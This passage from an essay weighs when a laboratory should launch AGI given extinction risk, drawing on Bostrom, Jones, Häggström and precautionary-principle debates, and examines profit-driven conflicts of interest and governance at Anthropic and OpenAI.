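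Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than hastening technological progress, even though delay has an enormous opportunity cost. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each of them, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that are possible, while extinction would lose them all. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the settled future would last a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years.

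Suppose the laboratory could launch today with a 5% risk or wait fifty years and launch with a 4% risk. On the impersonal view, which counts future people as well as those now alive, it should wait, because a one-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of ten million years. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, it should launch today. About 71% of them would die during the wait, on Bostrom's figures, and their average expected remaining life would fall from 1,330 years to about 414.

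In a section on person-affecting views, *Astronomical Waste* already says that supporters of these views should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper quantifies this point and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, so the difference between the two papers does not mean that Bostrom changed his mind.

Even the impersonal view doesn't always favour waiting, because other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could destroy civilisation in the meantime. In Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, the right time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, waiting fifty years to reduce the risk from AGI by one percentage point would add nearly five percentage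 points of risk from those dangers.

Each view has implications that most people find hard to accept. A pure person-affecting view would let one generation risk humanity's whole future to extend its own lives. The impersonal view can instead demand too much of people alive now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent argument from the value of the far future would require cutting existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from them. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

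Most people probably care to some degree about both people alive today and those born later, and even modest concern for future people changes when a laboratory should launch. If everyone alive would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for later generations, and safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, the laboratory with a 5% risk should wait about five years. Its risk at launch would then be just under 3%.

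### Growth against extinction

Economists have approached the same choice by asking how much extinction risk a richer world would justify. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the study in 2024.

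When society should stop the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. American agencies' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. As people grow richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Jones shows that society should stop the AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten in this case.

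Suppose pursuing artificial general intelligence carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If well-being rises by the same amount with every doubling of income (log utility), society should stop pursuing it only after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. Economists often assume instead that well-being approaches a ceiling, and the coefficient of risk aversion measures how sharply it levels off. If the coefficient is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start under either assumption.

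A second model treats extinction as a one-time risk at launch, which is closer to the 5% laboratory. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and if it immediately brings unlimited consumption. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, which in his model would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
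|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable have little more to gain. Longer life justifies much more risk because, as Jones explains, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying. The 5% laboratory should narrowly refuse if it offers only fast growth, but go ahead if its cures would also double lifespans.

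Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach similarly cautious results about growth. With realistic risk aversion, their imaginary planner would give up a great deal to avoid extinction. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might choose not to build the AI at all. They could reverse this result only by assuming that well-being can rise without limit.

Jones also has a result that seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is because his model offers only two options, using the AI now or never, so refusing it leaves every later generation with shorter lives too. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that waiting only postpones the benefits. Whether a long view favours caution therefore depends on whether humanity could still use the AI later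 if it refused today.

Jones acknowledges leaving out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could justify lower limits.

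In a later study, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts from the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. After allowing for the possibility that safety spending may not work well, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, and the average across his simulations is above 8%. These figures give no weight to future generations, so even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to spend heavily on safety.

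### Häggström's objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, reacted to the 2026 paper with alarm. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom answer anyone who calls the paper's recommendations reckless by saying he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly when the analysis they have postponed might come too late.

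Bostrom has replied to similar critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that philosophers normally examine one part of a complicated question at a time. That is a reasonable defence of the research, and the paper's subtitle does make clear that it is about existing people, but it is a weaker defence of the wording. The abstract opens with the claim that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and omits the qualification that this is true only if future generations don't count.

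Häggström also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live, but ignore most of what they want. He does not expect the average person to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people who are terminally ill do accept dangerous operations, but healthy people in their thirties don't usually see themselves that way. Bostrom does consider one such preference, concern for relatives. He expects it roughly to cancel out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out concern for people not yet born, which Häggström says he has.

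In the models, launching at once is sometimes the best choice even with a 95% risk of doom, a result Häggström finds abhorrent. In the basic timing model this happens only if safety research is almost useless, cutting the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. If waiting didn't reduce the risk at all, a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life would average 70 years, which is still more than a certain 40.

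Averages of this kind also don't show who gains and who dies. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population killed at launch. The first sum would then favor a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the other 4% another 1,400 years each, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would call that launch a success. A defender could add a rule against sacrificing some people for others, but that rule would be an ethical limit that is not part of the sum.

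### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom accepts this, and imagines learning that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI, when it would be far safer, because most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. A rough calculation for the 5% laboratory gives a similar result. If the yearly chance of dying fell to a tenth of its present level, and safety work cut the AI risk by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from zero to about ten years, and the risk at launch would be 1.7%.

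Bostrom's paper treats a breakthrough that extends lives without AGI as a variation on the main case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. That may be right, but its probability is as important to the result as the chance of doom, and he varies the chance of doom far more thoroughly.

Narrower AI might also provide a good part of the benefit. Jones mentions protein folding and drug discovery as areas where AI already helps, and a program that predicts the shape of a protein doesn't need to be able to run a company or write its own successor. Some of the medical technology that investors backed in 2026 is similarly specialised, such as Coherence Neuro's planned implant for brain tumours. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, the prospect of halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about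 5% to 29%. If narrower tools could halve the death rate by themselves, that benefit would no longer count in favour of AGI, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 4%.

Bostrom replies that systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Medicines designed by a superintelligence would face the same obstacles, although it might predict the results of some trials. His models omit these delays and assume that the death rate falls on the day of the launch. Allowing for a twenty-year lag, however, only reduces the threshold in the first sum from 97% to about 95%. A better reply for Bostrom would be that curing diseases one at a time does not stop ageing. Someone saved from cancer at 80 may die of heart failure at 84, so specialised tools might never provide the centuries of life on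 which his highest thresholds depend.

### What superintelligence would be good for

All these calculations assume that a superintelligence under human control could solve our largest problems. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, disputes this. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their lives, so an AI could be superhuman in many respects and still lack the abilities a particular problem requires. The chapter also argues that problems such as poverty and climate change are hard partly because many people would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would need to persuade them and be morally acceptable to them, and there may be no such solution.

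The chapter's doubt about whether fluency with language can lead to scientific creativity has dated, since AI has now settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations. Its point about cooperation still holds. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics can usually cure it, and a better antibiotic would not by itself pay for clinics. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help people coordinate as well as invent, for instance by advising them on how to avoid wars, but governments often ignore the good advice on avoiding wars that already exists.

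Doubts like these ought to weaken the case for speed, but they barely affect the conclusion of Bostrom's first calculation. Suppose a successful launch by the 5% laboratory had only a 1-in-600 chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise changed nothing. Launching would still give people slightly more expected years than never launching. Supporters can take this as a sign that the argument is robust, but it can also be a reason to distrust the method, since a large enough prize will justify almost any gamble, however small the chance of winning.

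## Profit and the judgement of risk

Every calculation about when to launch depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but the people who know most about an unreleased system usually work for the company that would profit from releasing it. The leaders of the 5% laboratory looked at their evidence honestly, but outsiders can't assume this of a real company. Some critics go further and dismiss whatever AI companies say about AGI because the companies are after money. These critics confuse whether a developer's motive is bad with whether its reasons are good.

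### Motives and reasons

A chief executive who only wants to get rich might repeat the argument that people will die if AGI's cures are delayed, and add that the risk is small enough to accept. The argument is as strong as it would be coming from a hospital charity, because its premises are about diseases and risks, not the speaker. To refute it, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. Likewise, a company that calls for a ban on AGI to protect its own products may still be right about the danger.

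A speaker's motives matter more when listeners cannot check a premise. The number of people who die of tuberculosis is easy to look up, but few people outside a laboratory can check its claim that a new system carries a 5% risk, because the laboratory controls the system, runs most of the tests and decides which results to publish.

A small calculation shows how far to discount such a claim. Suppose outsiders think the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, so their average estimate is 12.5%. If the true figure is 5%, the company always reports 5%. If it is 20%, the company still reports 5% half the time, through dishonesty or wishful thinking. On hearing "5%", outsiders should think it two-thirds likely to be right and lower their average estimate to 10%. The same report from an infallible tester would lower it to 5%. If the company would report 5% whatever the truth, the estimate should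 stay at 12.5%. A self-interested reassurance should never raise the estimate, because at worst it is uninformative.

Self-interest can also inflate estimates of risk. A campaign group that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to prefer a high figure, and a company may want its product to sound formidable. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, which it had to publish before selling shares, warned investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) treats the effort put into such warnings as remarkable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the same document played the danger down. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, even though it could hurt the company, because investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk.

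### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, may distort someone's judgement about a primary duty. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the standard definition in 1993, with doctors and medical researchers in mind. Their primary duties are to patients and to valid research, and payments from a drug company might influence how they carry out those duties. By this definition, a conflict exists even if nobody has judged badly, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case because nobody, including the judge, could be sure that the shares hadn't affected the ruling.

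An AGI developer's primary duty here is to avoid exposing other people to unjustified danger, and its secondary interest is the value of the company. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders was worth over $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, far more than most founders give, but the rest would still be worth about $4 billion each. The pledged shares also create some conflict of interest, because someone who plans to give away $16 billion still wants the shares to keep their value.

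Giving a decision to somebody without a stake in it is a stronger remedy for a conflict of interest than disclosure, which leaves the same person in charge. OpenAI and Microsoft did this for a question about money. Originally, OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, which would effectively have ended the partnership with Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. If Microsoft can't be expected to rely on OpenAI's word about when its own rights end, the public has at least as good a reason to want an independent judgement of the dangers of AGI.

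### Why a firm accepts more risk than society should

A large profit suggests a large benefit, because a company normally makes money by selling people something they value at more than its price. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and presumably most of them find its models useful. This is a reasonable defence of profit, but it covers only buyers and sellers, and an AGI accident could hurt other people.

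A hypothetical firm worth $1 trillion is about to launch a system with a 5% chance of disaster. If the launch succeeds, the world gains $10 trillion, of which the firm keeps $4 trillion. If it fails, 40 million people die. At $10 million a life, the figure Jones used, that is a loss of $400 trillion, but the firm can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth.

| | The firm | Everyone, including the firm |
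|---|---|---|
| Gain from success (95% chance) | $4 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Loss from failure (5% chance) | $1 trillion | $400 trillion |
| Average result | gain of $3.75 trillion | loss of $10.5 trillion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 80% | 2.4% |

The last row applies the rule that a gamble with a possible gain G and a possible loss L pays on average if the chance of failure is below G / (G + L). The firm can apply this rule correctly, with an honest estimate of the risk, and still launch when it shouldn't. A conflict of interest would make matters worse by distorting the estimate.

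The problem is the cap on the firm's loss, not its share of the gain. A firm that kept $4 trillion of the benefit but had to pay for all the damage would accept a risk of only about 1%, which is less than society should accept. Companies that develop safe and useful things likewise often do too little, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

The firm's owners would also die in a real catastrophe, so their losses aren't capped at the value of their shares, and they have a strong reason to avoid extinction. But their own deaths would be only part of the full loss, which includes everyone else's lives. On Bostrom's figures, an owner who cared only about their own lifespan might still accept a very high risk.

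### What liability and insurance would change

Legal liability is meant to remove the cap by making a firm pay for the harm it does. It works well when the victims can sue and the firm can pay. An injured patient, or the patient's family, can sue the maker of a faulty brain implant, and the company can usually pay the damages. In the example above, the firm could pay only a four-hundredth of the damage before going bankrupt. Stricter liability would not change its decision, because it already stood to lose everything it had.

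Compulsory insurance could help in principle. An insurer that expected to pay about $20 trillion on average would charge at least that much for cover, which is five times what the firm hopes to gain, so the firm would cancel the launch. But no insurer could pay $400 trillion, which is more than three years of the world's output. Insurance is more useful for smaller AI accidents, where the insurer has a reason to inspect the firm's safety work because its own money is at stake.

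Neither method works for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, pay or receive the money. An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for a dollar and never pay a claim, so the premium would not reflect the danger. Share prices have the same defect. thezvi notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor has no financial reason to distinguish a company with a 1% chance of causing extinction from one with a 10% chance.

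The law would therefore have to act before the catastrophe, since afterwards there might be no courts to make firms pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, so that firms pay for some of the risk in advance. This works only if such accidents happen first. A government could instead charge a fee for each risky launch, but it would need a trustworthy estimate of the risk, and the best-informed estimate would come from the firm launching the system.

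### The money at stake

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 illustrates the financial pressure on a developer. Revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, thirteen times that of the same period in 2025. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, the company has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts the total at nearly seven times the $132 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments.

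Anthropic cannot cancel many of these contracts, so it would have to keep paying during a pause. At the third quarter's rate, a full year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months, and salaries and other costs would be extra. But Anthropic could afford a short pause. It would keep selling its existing models, and it raised more than $100 billion when it went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A pause of several years, which is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's models once a system is ready, would be much harder to pay for.

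Neurotechnology companies face similar temptations with far less money. They raised $2.3 billion in venture capital in 2025, up from $293 million a decade earlier, according to Mint. Rao (2026), *2025 Neurotech Funding Snapshot*, puts private investment more broadly at $4.8 billion across 140 deals, still less than Anthropic's revenue in an average month of the third quarter. A few companies get most of the money. In the period covered by Neurotech Reports' *funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes*, brain-computer interface firms took 76% of the capital but made only 36% of the deals, and one $650 million round for Neuralink accounted for 32% of the total.

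Elon Musk backs SpaceX's AI subsidiary and the BCI company Neuralink, and Sam Altman backs OpenAI and the BCI company Merge Labs. On a charitable reading, both men expect very powerful AI whatever they do, and want people to be able to keep up with it or use it more easily. Someone who sincerely believed that would have good reason to work on both technologies. On a suspicious reading, they are selling both a problem and its remedy, since people may want an implant more if they fear falling behind AI.

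Owning both kinds of company fits both readings equally well, so it isn't evidence for either. Better evidence would be what each man does when the two aims conflict, such as whether he would slow his AI company down if implants weren't ready in time. There is a conflict of interest on either reading, so when OpenAI invests in its chief executive's other company, someone with no stake in that company should judge whether the deal is good for OpenAI.

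### Companies designed to restrain profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that profit could distort their decisions, and both have unusual structures that are supposed to prevent this. Each is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider other people's interests as well as shareholders'. This permits directors to give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to, because the board decides how to balance those interests. Who chooses the board therefore matters more than the company's legal form.

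OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 with capped returns for investors. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its first investment. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business and with about a quarter of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose the change. The terms of the restructuring let a safety committee of the foundation halt the release of a model.

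In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability sees OpenAI's new structure as part of a shift towards profit. The company's 2023 mission statement promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the next version dropped "safely". Some investors had also put in $6.6 billion in 2024 on the condition that it would become debt if OpenAI did not convert. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replies that the nonprofit is still in control and now has the resources to pursue its mission.

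The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), although it gave only about $41 million in grants that year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year. But this wealth also gives the foundation a conflict of interest, because halting a profitable model would reduce the value of the shares that pay for its charitable work.

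Anthropic avoids that particular problem. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's seven directors, and the trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly.

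The Trust also shares power with the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the Trust can replace the directors it elects but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the usual stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

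Critics complain that ordinary shareholders have almost no say. Anthropic could reply that the arrangement is meant to stop shareholders from replacing the board, which they might do when safety became expensive. It openly warns them in its filing that its mission may cost them money. That reply works if shareholders only want profit, but they sometimes ask for more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives the example of Meta, which resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Protecting founders from investors also doesn't address the founders' own financial interest, which runs to billions. Only the Trust does, and thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

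Formal control may also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the board had gone. A board that tried to stop the launch of a dangerous system could meet the same resistance from staff whose shares depended on the launch, although this dispute was not about that. At Anthropic, on thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

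## Precaution when the probabilities are disputed

A board or regulator that can stop a launch still has to decide what to do when people disagree about the risk. Outsiders looking at the 5% laboratory's evidence might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% or at 50%, and a calculation of expected deaths is only as reliable as the probability used in it. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. All of them call for protective action before serious harm has been proved, but they differ greatly in what they require. Supporters often cite asbestos, which governments failed to restrict until scientists had proved that it caused lung disease, too late to prevent much of the damage.

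### Weak, strong and maximin

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version does not specify which measures to take.

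The strong precautionary principle requires the developer to prove safety. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defines it as a presumption that regulation should apply to any activity that poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand those threats. Whoever proposes the activity has to overcome that presumption. A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists endorsed a similar rule at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They also wanted decision-makers to consult the people affected and to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

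Maximin is the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities, so it is attractive when the probabilities are disputed. But it can also lead to absurd choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is the right choice because 6 is more than 5, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

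The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to certain situations. In an article on the ethics of climate change, Gardiner (2004) borrows three conditions from John Rawls, and his later work adds the last one below. Maximin is reasonable when:

- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about any gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
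- those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production, which is small compared with a possible catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single rule captures what precaution means.

### The laboratory and the volunteer

These rules disagree about the 5% laboratory, and also about a healthy adult who volunteers for an experimental BCI that might improve memory.

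| Rule | The 5% laboratory | The healthy volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | No verdict on the launch, but disputed figures do not excuse skipping safety measures | The operation can go ahead, with monitoring |
| Strong precaution | No launch until the laboratory has made its case | The operation can go ahead once the company has made its case |
| Maximin alone | No launch | No operation |
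| Maximin with Gardiner's conditions | No launch, if the cures matter little beside the risk of extinction | Usually no verdict, so the volunteer decides |

Strong precaution may not stop the laboratory, even though its own leaders think the launch might kill everyone. It requires the laboratory to make the case for launching but doesn't settle what would count as making it. Sachs points out that a regulator could ask the developer to prove that the benefits outweigh the costs. The laboratory could then submit Bostrom's calculation, in which a 5% risk is easily worth taking for people alive today, and the regulator would have to decide whether future generations count.

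For implants, strong precaution is ordinary medical regulation. Sachs gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to produce evidence that a new drug is safe, partly from tests on volunteers, before they can sell it. Those tests can still cause serious harm. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes a London drug trial that left six healthy volunteers critically ill in March 2006. The harm was limited to the volunteers because the drug could not spread to other people.

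Maximin is much cruder. The worst result of launching is extinction. If nobody else launches, the worst result of refusing is usually that people go on dying as they do now, so maximin rejects the launch, even if the risk of extinction is one in a billion. If a rival would launch anyway, extinction is possible whatever the laboratory does, and maximin no longer favours refusing. The volunteer could die in surgery and would probably stay healthy without it, so maximin forbids the operation. It forbids cosmetic surgery and most skiing for the same reason.

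Gardiner's conditions prevent these silly results. A volunteer who badly wants a better memory cares about the gain, so maximin does not apply. The laboratory's case is harder. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and outsiders whose estimates run from 0.5% to 50% have no reliable probability. But people with dementia care a great deal about a cure, and giving up AGI could cost far more than 2% of world production. One could reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This would satisfy the condition about gains, but only by assuming a moral claim that supporters of a launch reject. A reply that does not rely on that claim is that narrower AI might supply many of the same cures, so less would be lost by refusing to launch.

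A person's reason for focusing on the worst case also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons. Some people dislike not knowing the probabilities, so they decide as if the odds were unfavourable. Others give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. If research established that the laboratory's risk was exactly 5%, people with only the first reason would go back to weighing harms against benefits, while people with the second might still refuse to accept the risk.

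Minimax regret, another rule for cautious people, reverses the verdict on the laboratory. It tells them to choose the option with the smallest possible worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what they got and the best they could have got. On Bostrom's figures, never launching gives people alive today an average of 40 more years, while launching gives them either 1,400 years or none. They would lose 40 years if a launch ended in disaster, and 1,360 if they refused one that would have succeeded. Minimax regret therefore favours launching, whatever the probability of disaster. If refusing today only postpones the launch, counting future generations changes the answer again, because extinction would then be a far greater loss than the delay.

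### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral reason for attending to the worst outcome. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, treats Jonas's 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility* as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Technology can now end human life or damage it beyond repair.
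2. The effects of our actions reach further than our ability to predict them.
3. Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.
4. Therefore, when forecasts conflict and the stakes are total, we should act on the gloomy one.

Jonas thought that people readily fear their own violent deaths but feel little about the fate of those born long after them. He concluded that they have a duty to imagine that fate and let it frighten them, though he did not mean that they should panic. He also believed that fear is instructive, because we often discover what we value when something threatens it.

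The argument depends on the rule against gambling with humanity, which Jonas put forward as an axiom without claiming to prove it. Under this rule, no number of cures could make the laboratory's 5% risk acceptable. A volunteer who risks only their own life does not break the rule. But Jonas wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence, and he worried about biotechnology, so he might well have objected to implants that changed human nature in general.

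Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, shows that Jonas's idea of precaution is more demanding than precaution in law. Legal precautions are provisional, and governments can adjust them as evidence comes in. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and that the mere possibility of catastrophe was enough to require precaution.

The mere possibility of catastrophe is not enough to decide whether to pursue AGI, because fear of catastrophe counts against both choices. AGI might destroy humanity, but a pandemic that AGI could have stopped might also destroy humanity if we give AGI up. Jonas therefore needs some test of how plausible a catastrophe is, and then the disputed probabilities matter again.

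Critics also object that anyone who always gives more weight to bad news will end up with false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good reply, which is that science and regulation have different aims. Scientists can still believe that the risk is 5% while a regulator acts as if it were higher, much as engineers design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect.

*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists. He wrote, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock them when the disaster doesn't happen. That is fair, but it also means that a good outcome, such as the one after the pause on recombinant DNA, cannot show whether the alarmists were right.

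### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution gives no guidance, because in the cases that matter every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Launching AGI could cause extinction, delaying it would let people die of diseases it might have cured, and banning it might drive the work into secret military programmes. A regulator who insisted on proof of safety could not choose any of these options.

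Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to psychology. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to think of nature as kind. They easily call vivid dangers to mind, and they often ignore how unlikely those dangers are and what side effects a regulation will have. Some of this fits AGI, since robot uprisings are common in films while ordinary deaths from old age get little news coverage. But the same films could lead people to dismiss a real danger as science fiction, so we can't tell from the psychology whether the public's fear is too great or too small.

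One reply to Sunstein is that hardly anybody defends the principle he attacks. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works well for a food dye, because a ban would do very little harm, but less well for AGI, because the deaths during a delay would also be a severe harm. To use it, opponents of a launch have to add that extinction is much worse than those deaths, perhaps because it would also prevent every future life.

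Sachs answers that the burden belongs to whoever creates the risk. The laboratory creates the danger of a launch, while a regulator who delays it only leaves in place diseases such as cancer that the system might have cured. This argument supports delay for anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and some philosophers think that governments in particular have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them. It won't persuade someone who counts all deaths equally. Sachs is also right that strong precaution has not paralysed the areas of law that already use it, such as drug licensing, although some patients have died waiting for drugs that regulators later approved.

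Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle coherent but trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before taking precautions. It is still somewhat useful in this debate because it rules out the argument that governments should leave AGI alone until someone proves it dangerous.

### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that anyone who wants to restrict this freedom should judge the risks by the available science rather than public opinion, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. Under his principle, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to restrict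 a technology, not on its developers. More argues that people learn by experimenting, so requiring full information before acting would have blocked most past discoveries.

This is a strong case for letting the BCI volunteer go ahead. A failed implant harms one person who agreed to the risk, and surgeons can learn from it, whereas a failed launch by the laboratory may leave no survivors to learn from it. Anyone outside the laboratory would also struggle to meet the burden of proof, because the laboratory holds most of the evidence.

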